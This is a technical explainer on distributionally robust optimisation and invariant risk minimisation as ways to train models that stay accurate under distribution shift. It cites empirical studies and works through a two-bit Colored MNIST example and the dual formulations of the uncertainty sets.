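# Distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation for out-of-distribution generalisation

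## Why models fail on new data, and two ways to train against it

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are ways to train a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. DRO trains the model for the worst case among a stated set of possible test distributions. IRM looks for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same wherever the data come from. Both address a weakness of ordinary training, which picks up any pattern that lowers the average training error, including patterns that hold only because of how the data were collected.

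*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which an image classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. The classifier can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

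Real systems have made this mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The researchers also trained a classifier on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.06% on other photographs from the same locations and 41.04% on photographs from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar, so the animals themselves probably do not explain the difference. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high.

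Some definitions are needed before going further. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one camera, one hospital or one year. Each environment $e$ has its own probability distribution over inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM): it pools all the training data and minimises the average loss over the pool. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the model meets in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means keeping error low on data from a distribution not seen in training.

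A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments, such as a green background for the label "cow". An invariant feature, such as (one hopes) the animal's shape, has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. A group is a subset of the data defined in advance, often by a combination of label and attribute, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

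Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether larger models and more training data solve the problem, using 194 public models that match images to text descriptions. The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on a task where one attribute misleads and 0.05 on UrbanCars, a set of composed images in which both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong type of car. Training-set size correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.41). The largest model had only 3.6 billion parameters, so the study leaves open how well far larger models would do.

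Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o and o3. Every model scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on 124 real images with misleading cues, though the same models answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The researchers had collected the 124 images from GPT-4o's own errors, so the scores exaggerate how often such cues cause errors in practice, but models from several other companies also failed on them.

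### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and it matters a good deal which factor changes between the training data and new data.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons, which look different but follow the same labelling rule.

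In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes while $p(x \mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same but is more common, so a cough is now stronger evidence of it. To correct for the shift, Lipton and colleagues estimate the new frequency of the disease from the detector's outputs on unlabelled new patients and its error rates on labelled old ones, then reweight the training examples to match.

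Under subpopulation shift, the training distribution $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i(x,y)$ and the test distribution $\sum_i \beta_i p_i(x,y)$ mix the same subpopulations $p_i$ in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes satellite images that a model must classify by land use. Accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so a user with mostly African images would get much worse results than the overall average suggests. Koh and colleagues distinguish subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, where the test environments are absent from the training data, as with the new camera locations above.

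Finally, the relation between features and label, $p(y \mid x)$, can change, which many authors call concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives a simple example in which someone moves the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive, so some cases change label although nothing about them has changed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that a missing variable is a more common cause in tabular data. One of their tasks is to predict from nine recorded attributes whether a person earns at least $50,000. People with the same nine attributes can have different incomes in different US states because the table leaves out other things that affect pay.

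The cow on the beach does not fit neatly into this scheme. If we consider the whole picture, it is a covariate shift, because the correct label has not changed. But the classifier relies on the background, and the relation between the background and the label has changed. Much of the work on spurious features treats the problem in this second way.

No training method can cope with every change in $p(y \mid x)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a binary task in which the new distribution reverses the label probabilities, so any predictor that does well on the old task must do badly on the new one. A method therefore has to assume some limit on the shift, and DRO and IRM assume different limits.

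### The two objectives

DRO puts the limit in a set of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set (or ambiguity set), and solves

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the predictor whose highest risk under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ is lowest. The supremum, "sup", is the maximum wherever a maximum exists. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. If it contains all mixtures of the given groups, this is Group DRO, which minimises the largest group risk.

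IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective of Arjovsky and colleagues is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}},$$

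where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. That is: consider only representations on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once, and among these pairs of representation and classifier take the one with the lowest total risk. Such a pair is an invariant predictor.

The constraint excludes features whose relationship to the label changes between environments. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The best weight to put on "green" then differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes the background fails the constraint because no single classifier using it is optimal in both. For the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), the constraint requires the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$, to be equal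 across environments wherever the same features occur. The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice people train with IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty for each environment.

### Where the two ideas come from

DRO is much older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts how he worked out which demand distribution would make the seller's costs highest, then found the order quantity that kept this highest cost as low as possible. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973,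 dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst single value in a set. It treats far-fetched values the same as likely ones, so it can be too cautious to be useful. DRO is a compromise between robust optimisation and methods that assume a single distribution, because it keeps probabilities but allows for a whole set of distributions.

Decision theorists arrived at the same rule in a different way. In 1921, Keynes and Knight each distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and one with unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first, even when the odds on the second may be just as good. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) models a person who values each option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in a set. The DRO objective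 uses expected loss in place of expected utility.

IRM comes from causal inference, where a structural equation expresses a variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. In a small model from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ is pure noise, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise, so $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for example by fixing $X_2$ at a million, and every intervention creates a new environment. $X_2$ is an excellent predictor of $Y$ until an intervention changes it, but the equation that produces $Y$ from $X_1$ still holds after that intervention.

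Researchers had long known the general version of this fact: the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on the target itself. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) used it to find causes. The method tests subsets of the variables on data from several environments and keeps those for which the target's conditional distribution is the same in every environment. It then reports only the variables common to all the subsets it kept. With high probability, the true set of direct causes is one of these subsets, so the method seldom reports a false cause. If the environments are identical, too many subsets pass the test, and the method may report no causes.

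This works for a table with meaningful columns, such as the gene activity measurements that Peters and colleagues analysed. A photograph has only pixels, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of the label "cow". The search also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the test of invariance but replaced the list of candidate causes with a representation $\Phi$ learned from the raw input.

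### What each method costs and needs

Both methods give up some average accuracy on data like the training data. ERM minimises average training loss by definition, so a model trained for any other objective can at best match it on that measure. Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues constructed, illustrates this trade-off. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The researchers coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour is therefore right 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A model that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time, but it can reach that accuracy in all three environments.

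DRO usually raises the risk on common groups a little in order to lower the worst risk. A similar trade-off occurs without DRO or IRM. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic images with misleading cues, its accuracy on kinds of cue it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance dropped by about 14%. Giving up average accuracy also doesn't guarantee better OOD generalisation. *ODP-Bench* (2025), citing earlier comparisons, reports that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM in this respect.

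DRO requires the user to choose an uncertainty set. A set that is too small leaves out the distribution the model will actually encounter, while one that is too large includes implausible distributions and makes the model overcautious. Once the set is chosen, DRO can work with data from a single source. IRM doesn't require an uncertainty set, but it does require data from several environments that really differ. Two random halves of one dataset won't work because both follow the same distribution. The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it removes information that IRM relies on. MNIST's creators, for example, mixed digits from different writers across the training and test sets, which removed the evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

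The two methods also protect against different ranges of change. In the three-variable model, a least-squares fit on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 when the noise variance of $X_1$ and $Y$ is 10, and 0.95 when it is 20. If these are the two training environments, minimising the larger of their risks does not remove that weight. Under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the two risks, and minimising any such average puts most of the weight on $X_2$. The resulting predictor works for noise between the two training levels. The invariant predictor uses $X_1$ alone, with a weight of 1, and remains correct at any noise level and under any change to $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar but more general result for linear models, given enough sufficiently varied environments, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

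## Stating the expected shift: groups, environments and a worked comparison

Before training with DRO or IRM, someone has to decide what is likely to change between the training data and the data the model will be used on, and which recorded variable captures that change. In wildlife photographs, for example, the background is likely to change, and the camera's location indicates the background. Group DRO takes this information as groups, and IRM takes it as environments. Groups and environments have different requirements, and a poor choice of either can produce a worse model than ERM.

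### Measuring what changed

A small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used can help with the decision, even if it is too small to train on. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, or it may have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. People with the same recorded attributes may also have different chances of being employed in the two states.

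To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues compare the two states on the kinds of people that both have. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one, with input densities $p$ and $q$, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under each. They define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only where both densities are high. The rise in risk then splits into three parts:

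$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{change in } p(y \mid x)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

To turn training examples into a sample from $S$, we weight each one in proportion to $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. With samples of equal size, this is the probability that $x$ came from the new data. An ordinary classifier can learn to predict that probability, so we don't have to estimate the densities themselves.

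Each part suggests a different remedy. If familiar but hard inputs have become more common, reweighting the training data may be enough, while unfamiliar inputs need new data of that kind. If $p(y \mid x)$ has changed, new labels or additional attributes may be needed, and Cai and colleagues also see a use for worst-case and causal methods in this case. The same calculation works with a model's learned features in place of $x$. The middle part then shows whether the relation between those features and the label is stable.

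### Choosing groups for DRO

Without labelled data from the place of use, the choice of groups depends on knowledge of the task. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define one group for each combination of a label and the value of an attribute they suspect of misleading the model. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, which gives four groups. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", because the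 crowd workers who wrote the sentences tended to use these in contradictions.

Since Group DRO protects only against mixtures of its groups, some mixture of them needs to resemble the data in use.

An attribute that shows a gap in accuracy can be the wrong one to group by. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays and was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared in different proportions of men and women in the data. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

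Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. In the training data, a misleading attribute agreed with the label for 95% of one subgroup and 80% of another. In the test data, it agreed half the time. They trained 306 models using ERM and four methods of reducing bias, including Group DRO, and varied the grouping. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Some groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 over ERM, while others lowered it by up to 0.08, or 0.14 in one extreme case.

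Defining groups by both the label and the misleading attribute helped. Defining them by subgroup, where the accuracy gap was visible, did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments and didn't help the worse-off subgroup, as it was meant to. Accuracy on that subgroup was 70.5% with ERM, 69.4% with Group DRO or resampling by subgroup, and 77.9% with the same methods applied to pairs of label and misleading attribute.

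This is because some groupings can't reproduce the test distribution under any weighting. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each could get using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.527 without reweighting. Grouping by the label, the misleading attribute or the subgroup alone didn't reduce it, because the training data were already balanced on each of these. Grouping by pairs of label and misleading attribute reduced it to 0.113, and adding the subgroup reduced it to zero. Models tended to perform better with groupings that could reach a lower divergence, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

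Alloula and colleagues knew the test distribution exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. But practitioners can propose a plausible distribution for the deployment data and check whether some weighting of the proposed groups produces it. Small mistakes in the grouping seem to matter less. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference, and Group DRO still beat ERM when some group labels were wrong, although the benefit shrank once the errors passed 10%. Using random groups usually gave worse results than ERM.

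### Choosing environments for IRM

Random subsets of one dataset are too alike to serve as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create differences but destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

Peters and colleagues' rule is to split the data on a variable that the label does not affect, directly or indirectly, such as one whose value was fixed before the label's. Such a split leaves the distribution of the label given its direct causes unchanged.

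Suppose the task is to detect pneumonia in X-rays. Splitting the data by year of scan is reasonable, but splitting by hospital ward is not, because pneumonia sends some patients to intensive care. Most patients there without pneumonia have another serious illness, so a cloudy lung doesn't mean the same thing as it does on an ordinary ward. A model trained to find a stable relation between the lungs and the disease may then fail to find one. Avoiding splits on variables that the disease affects protects the invariance, but the permitted splits may still produce environments too similar to be useful.

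The analyst also has to choose how finely to split the data. Merging two environments leaves more data per environment, which makes statistical tests more powerful, but hides the differences between the two. Peters and colleagues show that merging can only reduce the number of causes their method is able to identify.

Groups for DRO don't have to follow the rule about the label. As Waterbirds shows, the label is often part of their definition.

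### Checking that the environments differ

A simple check is to compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then subtract the lowest value from the highest. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this before blaming an algorithm for poor results, and uses the median range over all features as a single score. For images, the score is computed on features from the last hidden layer of a model trained with ERM. The median can hide a few unstable features among many stable ones, so the individual ranges are worth checking too.

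Zhou and colleagues also prove that some variation between environments is necessary, at least in a linear model where environments differ only in how strongly the label influences the spurious features. If that strength is the same everywhere, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant features. If it varies, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the number needed. The variation also has to cover every spurious feature. For example, photographs from two countries with different amounts of grass can't show that a watermark is spurious if it is equally common in both.

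Their experiments on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% as the diversity score rose from 0.22 to 0.42. However, the researchers increased diversity by removing the shared link between bird and background, which makes the task easier for any method. ERM improved even more, from 68% to 84%. The score tracked the models' performance, but this comparison doesn't show that more varied environments caused IRM's improvement.

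Correlations can also mislead, because a feature's correlation with the label changes if the feature becomes more variable, even when the label depends on it in the same way. The tests that Peters and colleagues use avoid this by comparing regressions. One version fits a linear regression to all environments except one, predicts the labels in the one left out, and tests whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to all the data and tests whether the mean and variance of its errors differ between environments. Peters and colleagues run these tests on subsets of variables to find the ones that pass. To check environments, one can run the tests on all the features together. A failure is then encouraging because it means that something differs between environments, but it doesn't show that any invariant features exist, since the process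 that produces the label may also have changed.

### One problem solved four ways

A two-bit version of Colored MNIST, from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), shows how much depends on these choices. It keeps the original error rates. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ differs from $Y$ 25% of the time in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from $Y$ 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The two errors are independent, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(X)-Y)^2$.

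The check on environments works as it should here. The correlation between shape and label is 0.5 in both training environments, a range of zero. The correlation between colour and label is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, a range of 0.2.

Kamath and colleagues give the ERM and IRM solutions. The two DRO solutions below, and the further variations after them, are this report's own calculations using their model.

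**ERM.** With squared error, the best prediction is the expected label given the two bits. Let $\beta$ be the colour error. When both bits are $+1$, the label is $+1$ with probability proportional to $0.75(1-\beta)$ and $-1$ with probability proportional to $0.25\beta$. Call the best prediction in this case $a$, and call it $b$ when shape is $+1$ but colour is $-1$. Then

$$a = \frac{0.75-\beta}{0.75-0.5\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\beta-0.25}{0.25+0.5\beta}.$$

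If both bits change sign, so does the prediction. Pooling equal amounts of data from the training environments gives $\beta = 0.15$, so $a = 0.889$ and $b = -0.308$. Because $b$ is negative, the model follows colour when the bits disagree. It therefore gets the sign wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, where its loss is 0.985. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of only 0.5.

**DRO over the two environments.** We want the predictor whose larger training risk is as low as possible. For a predictor with values $a$ and $b$, the risk at colour error $\beta$ is

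$$R_\beta(a,b) = \tfrac12\left[1 - 2(0.75-\beta)a - 2(\beta-0.25)b + (0.75-0.5\beta)a^2 + (0.25+0.5\beta)b^2\right].$$

Colour is less reliable in the 20% environment, so we try the best predictor for that environment. Setting $\beta = 0.2$ in the earlier formulas gives $a = 0.55/0.65 = 0.846$ and $b = -0.05/0.35 = -0.143$. This predictor's risk is 0.264 in the 20% environment and 0.182 in the 10% environment. Any other predictor has a risk above 0.264 in the 20% environment, so none has a lower worst-case risk, and this is the DRO solution. It still follows colour when the bits disagree, though with less confidence than ERM. Its test loss, at $\beta = 0.9$, is 0.834.

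**Group DRO over pairs of label and colour.** Now pool the training data and form four groups, one for each combination of $Y$ and $X_2$. Take either colour, and let $u$ be the prediction for that colour when shape is $+1$ and $v$ the prediction when shape is $-1$. Within each group, shape is right 75% of the time, so the risks of the two groups with this colour are

$$R_{+} = \tfrac12\left[0.75(1-u)^2 + 0.25(1-v)^2\right], \qquad R_{-} = \tfrac12\left[0.25(1+u)^2 + 0.75(1+v)^2\right].$$

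The larger of the two is at least their average, which simplifies to

$$\frac{R_+ + R_-}{2} = \tfrac14\left[(1-u+u^2) + (1+v+v^2)\right].$$

This average is lowest at $u = 0.5$ and $v = -0.5$, where it equals 0.375. At that point $R_+$ and $R_-$ are both 0.375, so the larger risk reaches its lower bound. The other colour gives the same answer. Group DRO therefore predicts $0.5$ or $-0.5$ according to shape and ignores colour. Its risk is 0.375 in all four groups, and so in any mixture of them, including the test mixture.

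**IRM.** Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors are invariant here. One depends on shape alone and the other always predicts 0. We can see why the alternatives fail. If the representation keeps only colour, the expected label for colour $+1$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. If it keeps both bits, the expected label when both are $+1$ is 0.929 in one and 0.846 in the other. With shape alone, it is 0.5 in both. Of the two invariant predictors, the one based on shape has the lower risk, so IRM chooses it and reaches the same solution as Group DRO. (The simplified form of IRM that IRMv1 approximates finds this predictor too, but it fails on a variant with a more reliable shape bit.)

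| Method | Bits agree | Bits disagree | Risk, 10% environment | Risk, 20% environment | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| DRO over environments | 0.846 | −0.143 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| Group DRO over label and colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

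The predictions in the table are for a shape bit of $+1$, so a negative number means that the model sides with colour.

### Changing the groups instead of the method

The two versions of DRO use the same training data and the same rule, but one has a test loss more than twice as high as the other. Mixing the two environments can only produce colour errors between 10% and 20%, so the test distribution is far outside the uncertainty set. The four groups of label and colour can be mixed to give any colour error, and the test distribution is the mixture with 90% of its weight on the two groups where colour and label disagree.

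Grouping by colour alone or label alone does worse still, with a test loss of 0.985, because Group DRO then returns the ERM predictor. For colour, this is because a model that sees colour can already minimise the risk for each colour separately. For label, it is because ERM has the same risk on both labels and no predictor has a lower average risk. Alloula and colleagues also found, with real images and text, that grouping by the label or the misleading attribute alone didn't help.

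IRM is just as sensitive to the choice of environments. If we use the four groups of label and colour as environments, each contains only one label, so the best prediction is always $+1$ in two of them and always $-1$ in the other two, even for identical inputs. No representation satisfies the constraint. If we use the two colours as environments, we break the rule of Peters and colleagues, because colour depends on the label. A representation that keeps colour never produces the same features in both environments, so the constraint does not restrict it, and IRM returns the ERM predictor.

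So the choice of groups or environments can matter more than the choice between DRO and IRM. Both find the same predictor here if the data is divided suitably, but either may do no better than ERM if it isn't. Group DRO requires a colour label for every training image, whereas IRM requires only a label for the environment each image came from.

The best division also depends on how large a shift we expect. If the colour error stays between 10% and 20% in use, DRO over the two environments is better, because its worst risk is 0.264, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that ignores colour.

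## Training against all distributions near the training data

Choosing groups or environments requires some idea of what will change. A user who has no such idea can let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within a given radius of the training distribution. The user then has to choose only the radius and a measure of distance. Under some measures, the worst-case distribution can differ from the training data in how often each example occurs, while under others the examples themselves can differ.

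### Reweighting the examples

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ another distribution. The likelihood ratio $L(z) = dQ/dP(z)$ tells us how many times more common the example $z = (x,y)$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. An $f$-divergence turns these ratios into a single number,

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[f(L(Z))\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t$, and the chi-square divergence uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$. (Some authors leave out the $\tfrac12$, which doubles every chi-square radius.) The worst-case risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ over a ball of radius $\rho$ is

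$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta) = \sup_{L \ge 0} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[L(Z)\,\ell(\theta;Z)] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_P[L(Z)] = 1,\; \mathbb{E}_P[f(L(Z))] \le \rho \right\}.$$

So $L$ is a set of weights on the training examples. The weights average 1, and the radius limits how uneven they can be.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, uses a simpler limit, capping each weight at $1/\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the distributions within this limit are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is therefore the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses.

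If eight of ten training examples have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 2 and one has a loss of 4, the mean loss is 0.68. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the highest permitted weight is 5, so the worst case puts that weight on each of the two large losses and zero on the rest. The CVaR is the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3.

### The dual problem

Training on the definition directly would mean solving for the worst weights again after every change to the model. The dual problem avoids this by replacing the maximum over many weights with a minimum over one or two numbers. To derive it, we attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the condition that the weights average 1 and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the radius. The best weight for each example then depends only on that example's loss, and we get

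$$\mathcal{R}_f(\theta) = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\, \eta} \left\{ \lambda\rho + \eta + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] \right\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_t \{st - f(t)\}.$$

For CVaR and the chi-square ball, $\lambda$ drops out:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \right\}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\chi^2}(\theta) = \inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} \right\},$$

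where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. We can check the CVaR formula on the ten losses. For any $\eta$ between 0.1 and 2, only the two large losses exceed $\eta$, and the expression is

$$\eta + 5 \cdot \frac{(2-\eta) + (4-\eta)}{10} = 3.$$

It is higher outside that range, for example 3.4 at $\eta = 0$ and 3.5 at $\eta = 3$. The minimum is 3.0, as before.

In these two formulas, examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ have no effect on training. Above the threshold, CVaR gives every example the same weight, while the chi-square ball gives weights proportional to $\ell - \eta$. The KL ball has no threshold and gives every example a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, where a smaller $\gamma$ corresponds to a larger radius.

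The table compares the three on the ten losses. To make the comparison fair, the chi-square and KL balls are just large enough to contain the worst distribution under CVaR, with radii of 2 and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ respectively.

| Uncertainty set | Weight on each loss of 0.1 | Weight on the loss of 2 | Weight on the loss of 4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
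| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Chi-square, radius 2 | 0.07 | 3.12 | 6.34 | 3.17 |
| KL, radius 1.61 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.44 | 3.55 |

The KL ball gives the second-worst example less weight than ERM does because the exponential puts so much weight on the worst one. This concentration helps if the worst example represents a neglected group, but hurts if the example is mislabelled.

Large models train on small random batches, and the worst fifth of a batch isn't a fair sample of the worst fifth of all the data. If we draw five of the ten examples at random, the worst fifth is the single largest loss in the batch. That loss averages about 2.58 over all possible batches, below the true CVaR of 3.0. One way to avoid this bias is to fix $\eta$ and minimise the expectation inside the dual, which a batch can estimate without bias, then search over $\eta$ separately. A 2025 doctoral thesis,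 *Statistical Learning from Shifting, Indirect, or Unseen Data*, instead develops a gradient estimate whose bias and variance shrink as training proceeds. It focuses on spectral risk measures, which weight losses by their rank, and proves that the resulting algorithm converges linearly, meaning that its error falls by a constant factor per step.

### Moving the data points

If the training data have no cows on beaches, no distribution in an $f$-divergence ball around them does either, because multiplying a frequency of zero by any weight gives zero. In an experiment that illustrates this limit, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on neural-network features to recognise handwritten digits, and replaced between 0% and 10% of the training images with typewritten digits. With 10% typewritten digits, DRO with a chi-square ball had an error of 0.61% on typewritten test digits, compared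 with 2.1% for ERM. With none, the error was 16.78% for DRO and 17.35% for ERM, and DRO was worse on the digit 6, at 38.39% against 35.63%.

The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs. It is the lowest average distance over which we have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If labels stay fixed and only inputs move, then

$$W(Q, \hat P) = \inf_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\lVert X' - X \rVert\big],$$

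where $\hat P$ is the training sample and $\pi$ ranges over the ways of matching training inputs $X$ with new inputs $X'$. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains everything we can produce by moving the data an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

For linear models, the worst case has a simple form. Suppose that the loss is $\phi(\theta^\top x; y)$ and that its slope in the score $\theta^\top x$ never exceeds $K$, so that $\phi$ is $K$-Lipschitz. For any $Q$ in the ball,

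$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi] \;\le\; K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big|\theta^\top(X'-X)\big| \;\le\; K\lVert\theta\rVert_*\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\lVert X'-X\rVert \;\le\; K\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*.$$

If no matching attains the infimum in $W$, matchings that come arbitrarily close to it give the same bound. The dual norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ is the largest change in the score that a move of length 1 can cause.

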